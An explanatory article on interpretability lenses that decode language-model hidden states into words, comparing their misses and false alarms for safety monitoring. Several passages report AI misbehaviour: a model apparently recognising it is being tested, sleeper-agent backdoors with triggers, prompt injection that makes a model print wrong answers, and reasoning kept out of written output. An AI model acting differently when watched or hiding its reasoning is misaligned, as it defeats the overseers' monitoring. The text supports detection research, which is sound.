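# Recall and Selectivity When Decoding Hidden States Into Words

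## Reading words from hidden states, and two ways to be wrong

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those numbers in stages, and turns the final ones back into text. The intermediate stages contain no words, but researchers have built several tools that translate them into words, mostly by reusing the components that produce the model's own output.

Much of the interest comes from AI safety. A model can work something out while producing its answer and never write it down, so someone who monitors only the written text will miss it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reported that words like "fake" and "fictional" sometimes surfaced inside Anthropic's Claude models during staged safety tests, which they took as a sign that the model had recognized it was being tested. How strong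 this evidence is depends on how often the decoding tool misses a concept the model is using and how often it lists one the model is not using, and a tool can do well on one of these measures but badly on the other.

### Tokens, layers and the hidden state

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each model splits text in its own way. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*).

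The model maps each token to a vector, usually several thousand numbers long, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. Part of the update comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text but not later ones. The vector at one layer and one token position is the hidden state. The literature also calls it an activation or a residual-stream activation, where the residual stream is the running sum that the layers add to. In the early layers, the hidden state encodes little more than the token at that position, but by the final layers it holds what the model needs to predict the next token.

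To predict the next token, the model multiplies the final hidden state by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives one score per token. The softmax function converts the scores to probabilities, which are used to choose the next token. The model makes a prediction at every position in the text, although a chat window shows only the prediction at the last position.

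The unembedding matrix can be applied to a hidden state from any layer, because each layer adds to the vector without changing its number of entries. Louapre (2026), in *J-Space*, tried this on Gemma-3-4b, a small open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". To continue sensibly, the model has to get from webs to a spider and from a spider to its eight legs. "Spider" is an intermediate concept, which the model must compute even though it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lower layers Louapre inspected gave "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26, and "eight" appeared at layer 29.

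Reading hidden states directly therefore works only in the late layers. The usual explanation is that the middle layers store concepts in different coordinates. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) explain in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that only the last few layers have to line up with the unembedding matrix, and that earlier layers can still rotate, amplify and mix the information. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that at layer 36 of a standard Qwen model, direct reading gave the token the model produced next an average probability of 0.003. This is well above chance, which is about 1 in 150,000 for a vocabulary of that size, but far too low for the reading to be usable. Correcting for the change of coordinates raised the probability to 0.019. Some of the remaining shortfall may be because the model has not yet determined its next token at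 that layer, in which case no change of coordinates would find it.

### The form that the lenses share

A lens is a decoder that gives a score to every token in the vocabulary at a given layer, without anyone having labelled examples of particular concepts for it. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, write all lenses in one form. In simplified notation, with h for the hidden state, T for whatever the lens does to it at that layer, and W for the unembedding matrix:

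scores = W · T(h)

T contains two operations, whose order varies between lenses. Transport moves the hidden state from its layer's coordinates to those of the final layer. Normalisation rescales it as the model rescales its final hidden state. The model's unembedding matrix then scores the tokens, and the readout is the list of tokens ranked by score.

The lenses differ almost entirely in the transport. The logit lens, which Louapre's first experiment used, has none. The tuned lens learns a map that best reproduces the model's final prediction, and the Jacobian lens uses the average effect of a small change in the hidden state on the model's present and later outputs. On the same spider prompt, the Jacobian lens listed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first from layers 22 to 24, several layers before the logit lens showed anything similar.

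Transport makes the readout depend on how the map was fitted. He et al. fitted Jacobian lenses to one model, Ministral-3-8B, on English text and on Chinese text, and applied both to identical hidden states. At one layer, the two lenses gave different top tokens on every prompt. Refitting on different text in the same language changed the top token on at most 10% of prompts at that layer. Some of the readout therefore comes from the fitting text, so a Chinese word at the top is weak evidence that the model was computing in Chinese.

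### Probes

A probe is a different kind of decoder. It is a classifier that researchers train on labelled hidden states to detect one property, such as whether a passage is in Spanish. In the simplest case, it multiplies the hidden state by a learned vector, adds a constant, and outputs yes if the result exceeds a threshold. It does not detect anything else in the hidden state.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a probe for a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues averaged the hidden states over prompts in which the assistant answered yes to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, then subtracted the average over prompts in which it answered no. The resulting direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly,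 though the data used to find it contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour.

A probe needs a labelled dataset for each concept, so someone has to suspect the concept beforehand. A lens covers the whole vocabulary at once, but it can only return individual tokens. "Prompt injection", for example, has no token of its own, so if it appears in a readout, it appears as "prompt" and "injection" separately.

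The two are less distinct than this suggests. Gurnee and colleagues also use their lens in what they call a probe form, scoring the hidden state against the direction for one chosen word and ignoring the rest of the ranking. Counting errors requires something similar, because a ranking alone doesn't give a yes or no for each word. Either the word's score must pass a threshold, or the word must appear among the top k tokens for some chosen k.

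### Hits, misses and false alarms

Counting errors also requires knowing what a model is actually computing, which nobody can look up. Researchers commonly work around this by writing prompts that a model can hardly answer without a particular concept and comparing them with matched controls, which differ only in that concept. For example, if the hidden step in answering the test prompt is Mars, a good control has the same form but its hidden step is Venus.

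This settles whether a concept ought to be present, but not whether the model uses it. Gurnee and colleagues gave a Claude model passages in Spanish, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the readout at similar rates whether the task was to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, or just continue the text. When they swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the named language and author changed, but the continuation stayed in fluent Spanish. In the continuation task, "Spanish" in the readout is therefore a hit if the standard is presence and arguably a false alarm if the standard is use. Telling presence from use required an intervention. Barez and colleagues likewise point out that decoding in general may recover more from a hidden state than the model uses. The counts below use presence as the standard.

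Suppose we have 100 prompts on which the model must work out "Mars" and 100 matched controls. Decoder A lists the word on 80 of the Mars prompts and 40 of the controls. Decoder B lists it on 50 of the Mars prompts and 2 of the controls.

| | Mars present (100 prompts) | Mars absent (100 controls) |
|---|---|---|
| **Decoder lists "Mars"** | Hits: A 80, B 50 | False alarms: A 40, B 2 |
| **Decoder does not list it** | Misses: A 20, B 50 | Correct rejections: A 60, B 98 |

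Recall is how often the decoder reports a concept when it is present, and uses only the left column. The false-positive rate is how often the decoder reports the concept when it is absent, and uses only the right column. Precision uses the top row and is how often the concept is present when the decoder reports it, such as how often Mars was there when the decoder listed "Mars". Subtracting the false-positive rate from recall gives Youden's index, and dividing recall by the false-positive rate gives the positive likelihood ratio.

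| Measure | Decoder A | Decoder B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.50 | A |
| False-positive rate | 0.40 | 0.02 | B |
| Precision | 0.67 | 0.96 | B |
| Recall minus false-positive rate | 0.40 | 0.48 | B, narrowly |
| Recall divided by false-positive rate | 2 | 25 | B, by a wide margin |

An evaluation that reports only recall would rank A higher and would not show that A lists "Mars" on four in ten controls. The difference and the ratio are both higher for B here, but the two measures can disagree. If B had found 40 of the Mars prompts instead of 50, its difference would drop to 0.38, just below A's, while its ratio would be 20, still well above A's ratio of 2.

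The difference treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. With equal numbers of prompts on each side, A makes 60 errors in all and B makes 52. If a miss costs more than about 1.3 times as much as a false alarm, A becomes the better choice. The ratio measures something else, namely how far a listed word should move a reader's opinion. Starting from even odds that Mars is present, a listing by A brings the odds to 2 to 1 and a listing by B to 25 to 1, which are the precisions of 0.67 and 0.96 in another form. (Precision also depends on how common the concept is, and drops when it is rare.)

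Both combined figures are less reliable than they look. With 100 prompts per side, B's lead of 0.08 on the difference is about the size of its standard error. B's ratio of 25 is based on only two false alarms. Four would have halved it, and with none it would be undefined.

A and B may also be the same lens. Counting "Mars" as reported when it is anywhere in the top 50 gives more hits and more false alarms than counting it only in the top 5, so one lens could produce both sets of numbers at two cut-offs. AUROC avoids the need to choose a cut-off. It is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The sleeper-agent probe had an AUROC above 0.99. The drawback is that AUROC averages over every possible cut-off, including those with too many false alarms for a monitor to be usable.

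### A readout is never empty

A probe can return a negative result, but a lens cannot, because sorting 150,000 scores always puts something at the top, even if the hidden state contains nothing that a word could describe. The problem grows with the number of places where a word can appear. Gurnee and colleagues report results on 25 layers, so the top ten tokens at a single position fill 250 places.

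If the lists were random, this would hardly matter for one word fixed in advance, because "Mars" would have at most about a 1 in 600 chance of appearing in any of those 250 places. But some tokens turn up whatever the prompt. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* (2026), a self-described beginner's test on a small and old model, reports an extreme case. One heavily pruned version of the Jacobian lens seemed to beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, judged by how highly it ranked the model's next token. Over 60 prompts, it had put only nine different tokens in first place, all filler such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often the right next token, so a lens that lists them regardless of the hidden state can still score well on rank. Petrowitsch and colleagues found a milder form in a newer model, where the Jacobian lens raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers.

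Related words probably mislead readers more than filler does, because they look like findings. A hidden state about Venus may well raise the ranking of "planet", "orbit" and "Mars". A reader who reads 250 words without looking for a particular one will usually find something that seems to fit. Louapre remarks that a list containing "spider" looks convincing because we already know the intended answer.

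Gurnee and colleagues admit that they could make no sense of the top tokens at some positions and layers. They do not know whether the cause is noise (a false alarm in the table's terms), a concept with no single-token name (a miss), or real content that they failed to recognise (a hit). In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's request, Nanda (2026) expected the lens to miss some concepts and to produce many false positives, whether from errors of the method or from people misreading it. Nanda rated it clearly useful for generating hypotheses but less so for validating them, and wanted more data on its false positive rate.

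### Two meanings of selectivity

Selectivity, in the general sense, means reporting a concept when it is present and not on matched controls. B is more selective than A. No single formula defines selectivity, and the difference and the ratio are both attempts to measure it.

Work on backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on, shows how much the interpretation of a decoding result depends on the control. Petrowitsch and colleagues decoded the difference in weights between a backdoored model and the model it came from. For some backdoors, one of their methods ranked the trigger first or second in the entire vocabulary. But the trigger ranked just as high in control models, which they had trained on the same prompts, trigger included, with ordinary answers and no backdoor. The method had picked up what training taught the model to read, rather than the backdoor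 itself.

In the literature on probes the word has a narrower meaning, which comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019). They were worried that a probe might succeed through its own capacity to learn and not because of anything in the hidden states. Their remedy, as Barez and colleagues describe it, is a control task: give the inputs random labels, train the probe again, and see how well it does. Control-task selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one. A probe with 95% on the real labels and 90% on random ones has a selectivity of 5 points, and most of its success needs no connection between the hidden states and the property. (Gurnee and colleagues use "selectivity" in yet another way, for the finding that only some of a model's computations depend on the concepts their lens reads.)

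A probe can score well on selectivity in the narrow sense but poorly in the general sense. For example, a probe for "Mars" trained only on questions about Mars and recipes could do very well on the real labels and poorly on random ones, which would give it high control-task selectivity. It might still fire on every question about Venus, because its training never required it to distinguish between planets.

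## The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens is the simplest lens and needs no fitting. It takes a hidden state h from any layer and treats it as if it were the final one:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

W and norm are the model's own unembedding matrix and final normalisation. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, using OpenAI's GPT-2.

The tuned lens (2023) adds a fitted map at each layer to correct the logit lens. It works well for predicting the model's next token, but the logit lens is often better for finding an intermediate concept.

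### What the logit lens assumes

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) explains that the final hidden state is h plus all the updates from later layers. The logit lens sets those updates to zero, so its readout is what the model would predict if the later layers added nothing.

Setting the later layers' contribution to zero is arbitrary. If those layers add roughly the same vector on every input, the model can come to rely on it, and a hidden state without that vector is unlike what the unembedding matrix normally receives. The formula also does not account for the change of coordinates between layers. Belrose and colleagues examined this change in the open model Pythia 12B by comparing which entries of the hidden state vary together at each layer. The patterns were less alike the further apart two layers were, and the last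 layer often differed sharply from the ones before it.

How much this matters depends on the model. The logit lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2, but on GPT-Neo-2.7B (2021) it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of 32. On small versions of BLOOM and OPT (both 2022), the top token in more than half the layers was often just the input token. Petrowitsch and colleagues say the lens fails entirely on these two models, which slightly overstates the result. Echoes of the input are false alarms, but they are easy to discard because they can be checked against the prompt.

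These failures occurred mostly on older models. On newer ones, the logit lens typically errs by missing relevant words in the earlier layers. Gurnee and colleagues gave a Claude model a prompt with "Mars" as the hidden step and "red" as the answer. The logit lens listed both words in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea", while their Jacobian lens was already listing relevant words there. (Barez and colleagues treat the layer numbers for this model as percentages of its depth.) Gurnee and colleagues still call the logit lens very useful in practice, because in the layers where it works it shows much the same content as the Jacobian lens.

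The early noise can also produce false alarms. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, sorted top-ranked tokens by how common they are in English Wikipedia. In early layers, most of the logit lens's top tokens were outside the thousand most common, probably because tens of thousands of tokens are, so a nearly random pick usually would be too.

The lens also gives some tokens too much probability, even where its readouts look sensible, so these tokens can reach the top of the list with little support from the hidden state. Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability that the lens gave each token over a large body of text, then used the KL divergence to compare this average with that of the model's real output. The KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For GPT-Neo-2.7B it was 4 to 5 bits in most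 layers. On the same measure, the outputs of a small Pythia model and one about 75 times its size differed by only 0.0068 bits.

Token frequency helps the logit lens even on GPT-2, where the lens works unusually well. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the model's next token had a median rank between 1 and 43 at every layer of the smallest GPT-2. But GPT-2's final step adds an amount to each token's score that doesn't depend on the input and tends to be larger for common tokens. Without this addition, the median rank at the first layer worsened from 43 to 910. That is still far better than chance in a vocabulary of about 50,000, but few people would read that far down a list.

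### Training the tuned lens

The tuned lens changes the hidden state before normalising it:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(A·h + b))

The square matrix A corrects for the change of coordinates between layers. It can rotate, stretch and mix the entries of the hidden state. The vector b is the same for every input and stands in for what the later layers add on average. It is called the bias, which here means a term in the formula, not the statistical bias toward certain tokens described above. Each layer has its own A and b, while W and norm come unchanged from the model.

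Nobody has to label anything. Belrose and colleagues ran ordinary text through the model and adjusted A and b until the lens's probabilities came as close as possible to the model's final probabilities at the same position. The training loss is the average over the text of

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, p(v) is the model's final probability for that token and q(v) is the lens's. Training starts from the logit lens, with an A that leaves the hidden state unchanged and a b of zero. It runs for 250 steps of about 260,000 tokens each, and a full set of maps took under an hour on eight GPUs.

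The tuned lens's loss measures only how closely its output matches the model's final output. Suppose the model's final distribution gives "red" 90% and "Mars" 0%, and spreads the remaining 10% over other words. A lens that copies this distribution has a loss of zero. A lens that splits the 90% evenly between "red" and "Mars" has a loss of 0.9 bits, even if "Mars" is what the hidden state encodes at that layer. Training therefore teaches the lens to leave "Mars" out of its readout.

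Belrose and colleagues saw an advantage in training the lens on the model's output instead of human labels, because this does not reward the lens for learning anything the model has not learned. The argument is fair against some probes, but the lens can still predict at an early layer what the model will only compute at a later one.

The tuned lens was a clearly better predictor than the logit lens. Its predictions had lower perplexity (a measure of how badly predictions fit real text) on every family of models tested, and they put less excess probability on favoured tokens. It also gave usable predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. A lens fitted to LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from it, with at most 0.3 bits per byte of extra divergence from the model's output.

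Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the lens depends on the same parts of the hidden state as the model does. They searched for the directions whose removal changed the lens's output most, then removed each one from the model's hidden state and measured how much the model's output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89. This is good evidence that the lens responds to directions that affect the model's output, but weaker evidence that the hidden state encodes the words the lens produces, because a direction can affect the output "red" without encoding "red" at that layer.

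A different control bears more directly on selectivity. Belrose and colleagues applied both lenses to the weights of a small Pythia model, and scored how closely related the top tokens in each list were to one another. They then did the same with shuffled weights, which should contain nothing to read. These are the scores for one set of attention weights:

| | Real weights | Shuffled weights | Difference |
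|---|---|---|---|
| **Logit lens** | 0.116 | 0.070 | 0.047 |
| **Tuned lens** | 0.167 | 0.116 | 0.051 |

The tuned lens produced lists from shuffled weights that were as coherent as the logit lens's lists from real ones. Nearly all of the tuned lens's large improvement in the left column also appears when there is nothing to find, as Belrose and colleagues themselves point out. The test used weights, so the numbers may not carry over to hidden states. Still, a list of related words from a tuned lens is weaker evidence than it looks that the lens has found something.

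### The same word for every input

Gurnee and colleagues traced the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens in early layers to the vector b, which is the same for every prompt. In roughly the first third of their model, the two lenses assigned nearly the same direction to each token, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means identical. Yet their readouts disagreed strongly, and the disagreement almost disappeared when the researchers removed b. So A was leaving the hidden state almost unchanged at these layers.

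A toy example shows why training would produce this. The vocabulary has three words, there is no normalisation, and the hidden state is just the three scores for "Mars", "bread" and "the". One hidden state comes from a question about planets and the other from a recipe. The matrix A changes nothing, and the bias b adds 4 to the score for "the".

| | Scores without b (Mars, bread, the) | Top word | Scores with b (Mars, bread, the) | Top word |
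|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Planet question** | 2, 0, 1 | Mars, 67% | 2, 0, 5 | the, 95% |
| **Recipe** | 0, 2, 1 | bread, 67% | 0, 2, 5 | the, 95% |

Suppose the model's final distribution in both cases is 90% "the" and 5% each for "Mars" and "bread". Adding b cuts the loss from 1.46 bits to 0.09, so the lens predicts the model's output much better. But it is worse at detecting "Mars", because the word's probability on the planet question has fallen from 67% to 5% and the top word is now "the" in both cases.

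Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the lens ignores its input at these layers. Strictly speaking, the hidden state still has some effect, since "Mars" outranks "bread" on the planet question in the table. But in a real vocabulary, b can raise many common tokens above "Mars" and push it far down the ranking. Normalisation adds to the effect, because rescaling the sum of h and a large b shrinks h's contribution.

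Other models show a similar pattern, although its cause is in dispute. Gupta and colleagues applied published tuned lenses to four open models. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top words were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about 33% of the model's final predictions. By the final layer, about 80% of those early top words had changed. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the model, not the lens. They argue that the early layers have little context and so favour common words, which later layers replace with better ones.

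They checked this in two ways. First, they found that the average probability the tuned lens gave each token matched the average in the model's final output, so the lens was not inflating common words overall. Second, they retrained the lens with the weight of "the" in the loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still very often the top prediction in early layers.

Matching averages cannot settle the question, because a lens that returned the average distribution for every hidden state would match them perfectly. The retraining is better evidence, although "the" might have risen along with other common words if their directions are similar to its own. Gurnee and colleagues reached their result by separating A from b, which neither check does.

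The two accounts may be closer than they seem. If an early hidden state contains little about the next token, the best a fitted map can do is predict from how common each token is, and b is the easiest place to store those frequencies. The accounts still differ on whether the frequencies count as the model's own guess. This matters for a theory of how models work but much less for detection, because on either account a common word at the top of an early tuned-lens readout gives almost no information about the particular prompt.

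### Skipping ahead

In the middle layers the readout does depend on the prompt, but the tuned lens tends to give the model's answer instead of the steps that lead to it. On the Mars prompt, the Jacobian lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers, while the tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onward. On a prompt containing the sequence of a fluorescent protein, the tuned lens listed the next letter of the sequence, and on a poem it listed whitespace. "Mars" did appear in the tuned lens's readout in some layers, but it ranked below likely outputs.

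An early "red" could mean that the model had already worked out its answer by layer 38, or that the lens had filled it in. Gurnee and colleagues think the lens filled it in. In their view, the hidden state shows early on what kind of token the answer will be, here a colour, and the lens then gives the most likely token of that kind. Nanda similarly explains that a map fitted to the final layer captures what a hidden state tends to lead to as well as what it contains. If a hidden state is about basketball, the map will also pick up whatever the model usually goes on to compute from basketball. A matched control would help distinguish the two possibilities. If the tuned lens also listed "red" at layer 38 on a prompt whose answer was "blue", the word would have come from the fitting and not from a finished computation.

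Whether "red" is an error depends on what the reader wanted to know:

| Question at layer 38 | Correct answer | What a readout of "red" without "Mars" amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| What will the model output? | "red" | A hit |
| What intermediate concept is it using? | "Mars" | A miss |
| Has it already worked out its answer? | Unknown without a further test | Possibly a false alarm |

For safety monitoring, the intermediate concept usually matters most. If a model detects that it is being tested and then writes a refusal, a lens that skips ahead to the output would list the first word of the refusal and miss that the model had detected the test.

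Gurnee and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate the problem, so the examples alone don't show how common it is. But in their larger comparison, the tuned lens also recovered fewer known intermediate concepts than either of the other lenses, and almost none where the next token was just a full stop or a line break. Barez and colleagues repeat the finding about skipping, as do Petrowitsch and colleagues, but both cite Gurnee and colleagues for it, so the direct evidence comes from one team, which was also introducing a rival lens. The loss gives an independent reason to expect the effect, since any probability the lens puts on "Mars" increases the loss when the model is about to output "red".

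Results from other settings also suggest that fitting a lens to the output does little to help recover content. *LatentLens* (2026) compared lenses on models that take images as input by counting how many image positions gave an interpretable readout. The tuned lens beat the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points on one of four models and did worse on the other three. On one of those three, it helped in the early layers, then fell by 31 to 44 points at layers 24 to 31. A plausible reason is that the token a model would output at an image position has little to do with what the image shows.

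*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied function vectors, which are directions that make a model carry out a particular task when researchers add them to its hidden state. A simplified tuned lens made these vectors slightly less readable on four of six models. Its best result was on a Mistral model, where the share of listed tokens related to the correct output rose from 3.4% to 5.3%. Since the vectors affect what the model does, the lens was missing something the model could use. But this version of the lens could only rescale the entries of a vector, not rotate it. That seems to weaken the negative result, because such a lens is a poor test of whether the information is there in rotated form. The paper presents the limitation as strengthening the result.

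### Following the next-token prediction

The tuned lens is the right choice for seeing how a model's next-token prediction develops from layer to layer. Gurnee and colleagues found that it agreed with the model's final prediction more closely than the logit lens or the Jacobian lens at every depth. The Jacobian lens did worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. In the last few layers, all three converge on the same prediction.

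Even a tuned lens can be far from the model's final output. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) reports that at the input layer, the KL divergence between the tuned lens and the final output was about 7 bits for Pythia-2.8B and about 17 bits for GPT-Neo-2.7B, which both have 32 layers. The paper attributes the difference to GPT-Neo's weight tying, the use of one matrix both to turn tokens into vectors and to score the output. Tying may well play a part, and a pair of Qwen3 models showed the same pattern. But 17 bits is worse than giving all of GPT-Neo's roughly 50,000 tokens equal probability, which would give a divergence of at most 15.6 bits. A well-fitted lens should do at least that well, so some of the gap is probably due to poor fitting.

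Gupta and colleagues' study of multiple-choice questions is a good example of the tuned lens's proper use. The lens showed the letters A to D rising to the top of the ranking within the first half of Pythia-6.9B, after which the later layers selected one. To check this without the lens, the researchers took a hidden state from a task whose answers were "positive" and "negative" and inserted it while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter if they inserted the state in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" if they inserted it later. The layer where this changed agreed with the tuned lens on three of four models. The exception was Llama 3 8B, partly because the lens kept "neutral" near the top of the ranking on the positive/negative task, where it was not an option.

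Belrose and colleagues used the same kind of tracking to detect prompt injection, where text in the input tells a model to disregard its instructions. They took the prompts of nine multiple-choice tasks, added an instruction to print a wrong answer, and recorded the probability of each possible answer at every layer. They fitted outlier detectors to normal prompts only. With the tuned lens, AUROC was at or near 1 on five of the nine tasks. On one set of yes-or-no questions, a detector scored 1.00 with the tuned lens and 0.61 with the logit lens. The logit lens did better on a set of science questions, at 0.70 against 0.64.

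The task suits the tuned lens, because this attack works by changing the model's answer. Even so, decoding into words added little. A simpler detector, which measured how unusual the middle-layer hidden state was without decoding it, did at least as well on eight of the nine tasks.

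## The Jacobian lens and its later corrections

The tuned lens skips intermediate concepts because its training rewards it for predicting the model's output. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues published in July 2026, has no such training. It measures which words the model would become more likely to produce, now or later, if a hidden state changed slightly. The lens averages these effects over ordinary text and uses that average to translate hidden states into words.

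Two corrected versions, the R-lens and the J++ lens, followed within months. Their developers report that both recover known intermediate concepts better than the original. There is much less evidence that they also give fewer false alarms.

### From a small change to a list of words

Suppose we add a very small vector to the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t. The remaining layers pass the change on, and attention carries it to later positions, so it shifts the final hidden state at position t and every position after it. If the change is small enough, doubling it doubles each shift. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes this relationship. Its entry in row i and column j is how much entry i of the final state moves per unit of change in entry j of the original state.

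The Jacobian differs from text to text, because the later layers respond differently to different inputs. Gurnee and colleagues computed it on a thousand passages of 128 tokens each, from text resembling the data that models learn from in pretraining. They then averaged over passages, over starting positions t and over affected positions t′:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), over passages, t, and t′ ≥ t

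Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Each layer has its own J, while W and norm again come unchanged from the model. If J is the identity matrix, which leaves h as it is, the formula becomes the logit lens. Unlike the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens has no vector b that could push the same words to the top for every input. Fitting is slow because every passage needs one backward pass for each entry of the hidden state, but it happens only once per model.

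A two-dimensional example shows the steps. The vocabulary has two words, "Mars" and "red". The final hidden state consists of their scores, in that order, with no normalisation. At the middle layer, the model stores the concept "red" in the first entry and "Mars" in the second.

The fitting text has four passages. Three of them discuss planets, and there a change of 1 in the "Mars" entry raises the final score for "Mars" by 1. The fourth asks what colour a planet is, so the later layers convert "Mars" into "red". There the same change raises the score for "red" by 0.8 and does nothing for "Mars". With one row per output word and one column per middle-layer entry, the Jacobians are:

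| | Planet discussion (3 passages) | Colour question (1 passage) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Effect on "Mars"** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0.75 |
| **Effect on "red"** | 1, 0 | 1, 0.8 | 1, 0.2 |

Now take the hidden state (0, 2), which contains "Mars" and nothing else, and multiply it by each matrix:

| Transport | Scores (Mars, red) | Top word |
|---|---|---|
| **None (logit lens)** | 0, 2 | red, 88% |
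| **Jacobian of the colour question alone** | 0, 1.6 | red, 83% |
| **Average Jacobian** | 1.5, 0.4 | Mars, 75% |

The logit lens gives "red" because it reads "red" from the entry where the middle layer stores "Mars". The Jacobian for the colour question alone uses the right coordinates, but it measures how "Mars" affects the answer to this particular question. The average Jacobian gives "Mars" because in most of the text that entry makes the model more likely to output "Mars".

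Gurnee and colleagues argue that the Jacobian of a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with its use of the concept in that prompt. Averaging the Jacobian across texts is meant to isolate the disposition, which recurs from text to text, while the particular uses mostly average out.

They don't disappear completely. In the example, "red" keeps 25% of the probability, and would even if the hidden state came from a passage unrelated to colour. What counts as a general disposition also depends on the fitting text. If three of the four passages had been colour questions, the scores would be 0.5 and 1.2, and "red" would rank first again.

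The exact recipe for the lens matters fairly little. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that the reference code sums the effects over later positions instead of averaging them, and skips the first 16 positions of each passage because their statistics are unusual. For passages of equal length, the sum differs from the average over all pairs of positions only by a constant factor, which the normalisation removes. Gurnee and colleagues got fairly similar results when they held the attention patterns fixed, counted only effects on the same position, or counted only effects on later ones. Fitting the lens on ten passages was enough to beat the logit and tuned lenses at recovering known concepts, and going up to a thousand brought only modest gains. So fitting on still more text of the same kind probably won't remove the remaining errors.

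### Why a Jacobian should beat a regression

Nanda regards the Jacobian lens as a straightforward upgrade to the logit lens, and argues that it should pick up fewer merely correlated concepts than a regression such as the tuned lens. A regression learns which outputs tend to accompany a hidden state, for whatever reason, whereas a Jacobian picks up only outputs that change when the hidden state changes.

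For example, suppose that in the fitting text "Chicago" at one position often occurs with "basketball" at another, and that the later layers get "basketball" only from its own position. If "basketball" is on average 0.8 times as strong as "Chicago", a regression from the "Chicago" position to the final "basketball" score gives a slope of 0.8. The regression would then raise "basketball" in a passage about Chicago's architecture. The Jacobian gives a slope of 0, because changing "Chicago" does not change the "basketball" score.

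The argument doesn't cover concepts that the later layers compute from the hidden state. If they compute "red" from "Mars", changing "Mars" changes "red", and the Jacobian correctly includes that effect. So a Jacobian can also list "red" before the model has computed it, and only the averaging works against this.

There are also conditions under which a Jacobian and a regression are the same thing. Stein's lemma concerns a quantity g that depends only on h, where h follows a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. It states that

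average of ∇g(h) = Σ⁻¹ · average of g(h) · (h − μ)

The left side is an averaged Jacobian, and the right side is the slope of the best least-squares regression. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses an argument of this type to explain why the Jacobian lens comes close to the optimal linear readout, and characterises how much nonlinear and non-Gaussian behaviour makes the two differ. If they matched exactly, the Jacobian lens would have no advantage over a regression.

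Neither condition holds in a language model. The Chicago example violates the first, because the output depends on a second position as well as on h. The second fails because hidden states are notoriously non-Gaussian, with a few activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest, as Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*.

The gap seems to matter in practice. Gurnee and colleagues used the right-hand side of Stein's formula to build a separate lens for multi-token words. In early layers, this lens sometimes skipped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

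They also tested the lenses on two-step questions, such as the one about Mars, by removing the direction each lens assigns to the intermediate concept and measuring how much the model's output changed. Removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much, in KL divergence, as removing the logit lens's or the tuned lens's. As with the similar test of the tuned lens, this is better evidence that the direction affects the model's output than that it means "Mars".

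### Where the errors enter

Nanda nonetheless expected misses and many false positives, and each step of the method gives some reason to agree.

The first problem is that a Jacobian is accurate for small changes, but the lens multiplies it by the whole hidden state. For example, a later component might respond to a concept only above some threshold. Well below the threshold, the slope is close to zero, so a Jacobian computed there misses a concept that would have a large effect at full strength. At the threshold, the slope is steep, so the Jacobian exaggerates the effect.

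Averaging mixes good positions with bad ones. Gurnee and colleagues found that the individual Jacobians are sometimes heavy-tailed, meaning that a few are far larger than the rest. If a change has an effect of 1 at nine positions and −20 at the tenth, the average is −1.1, so evidence for the word is counted as evidence against it. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, also report that some positions contribute very noisy gradients that corrupt the average. Gurnee and colleagues found that medians did no better than means. They also saw no meaningful improvement from leaving out the first few tokens, or positions where the next token was punctuation or spacing. The noisy positions may be hard to identify with such simple rules.

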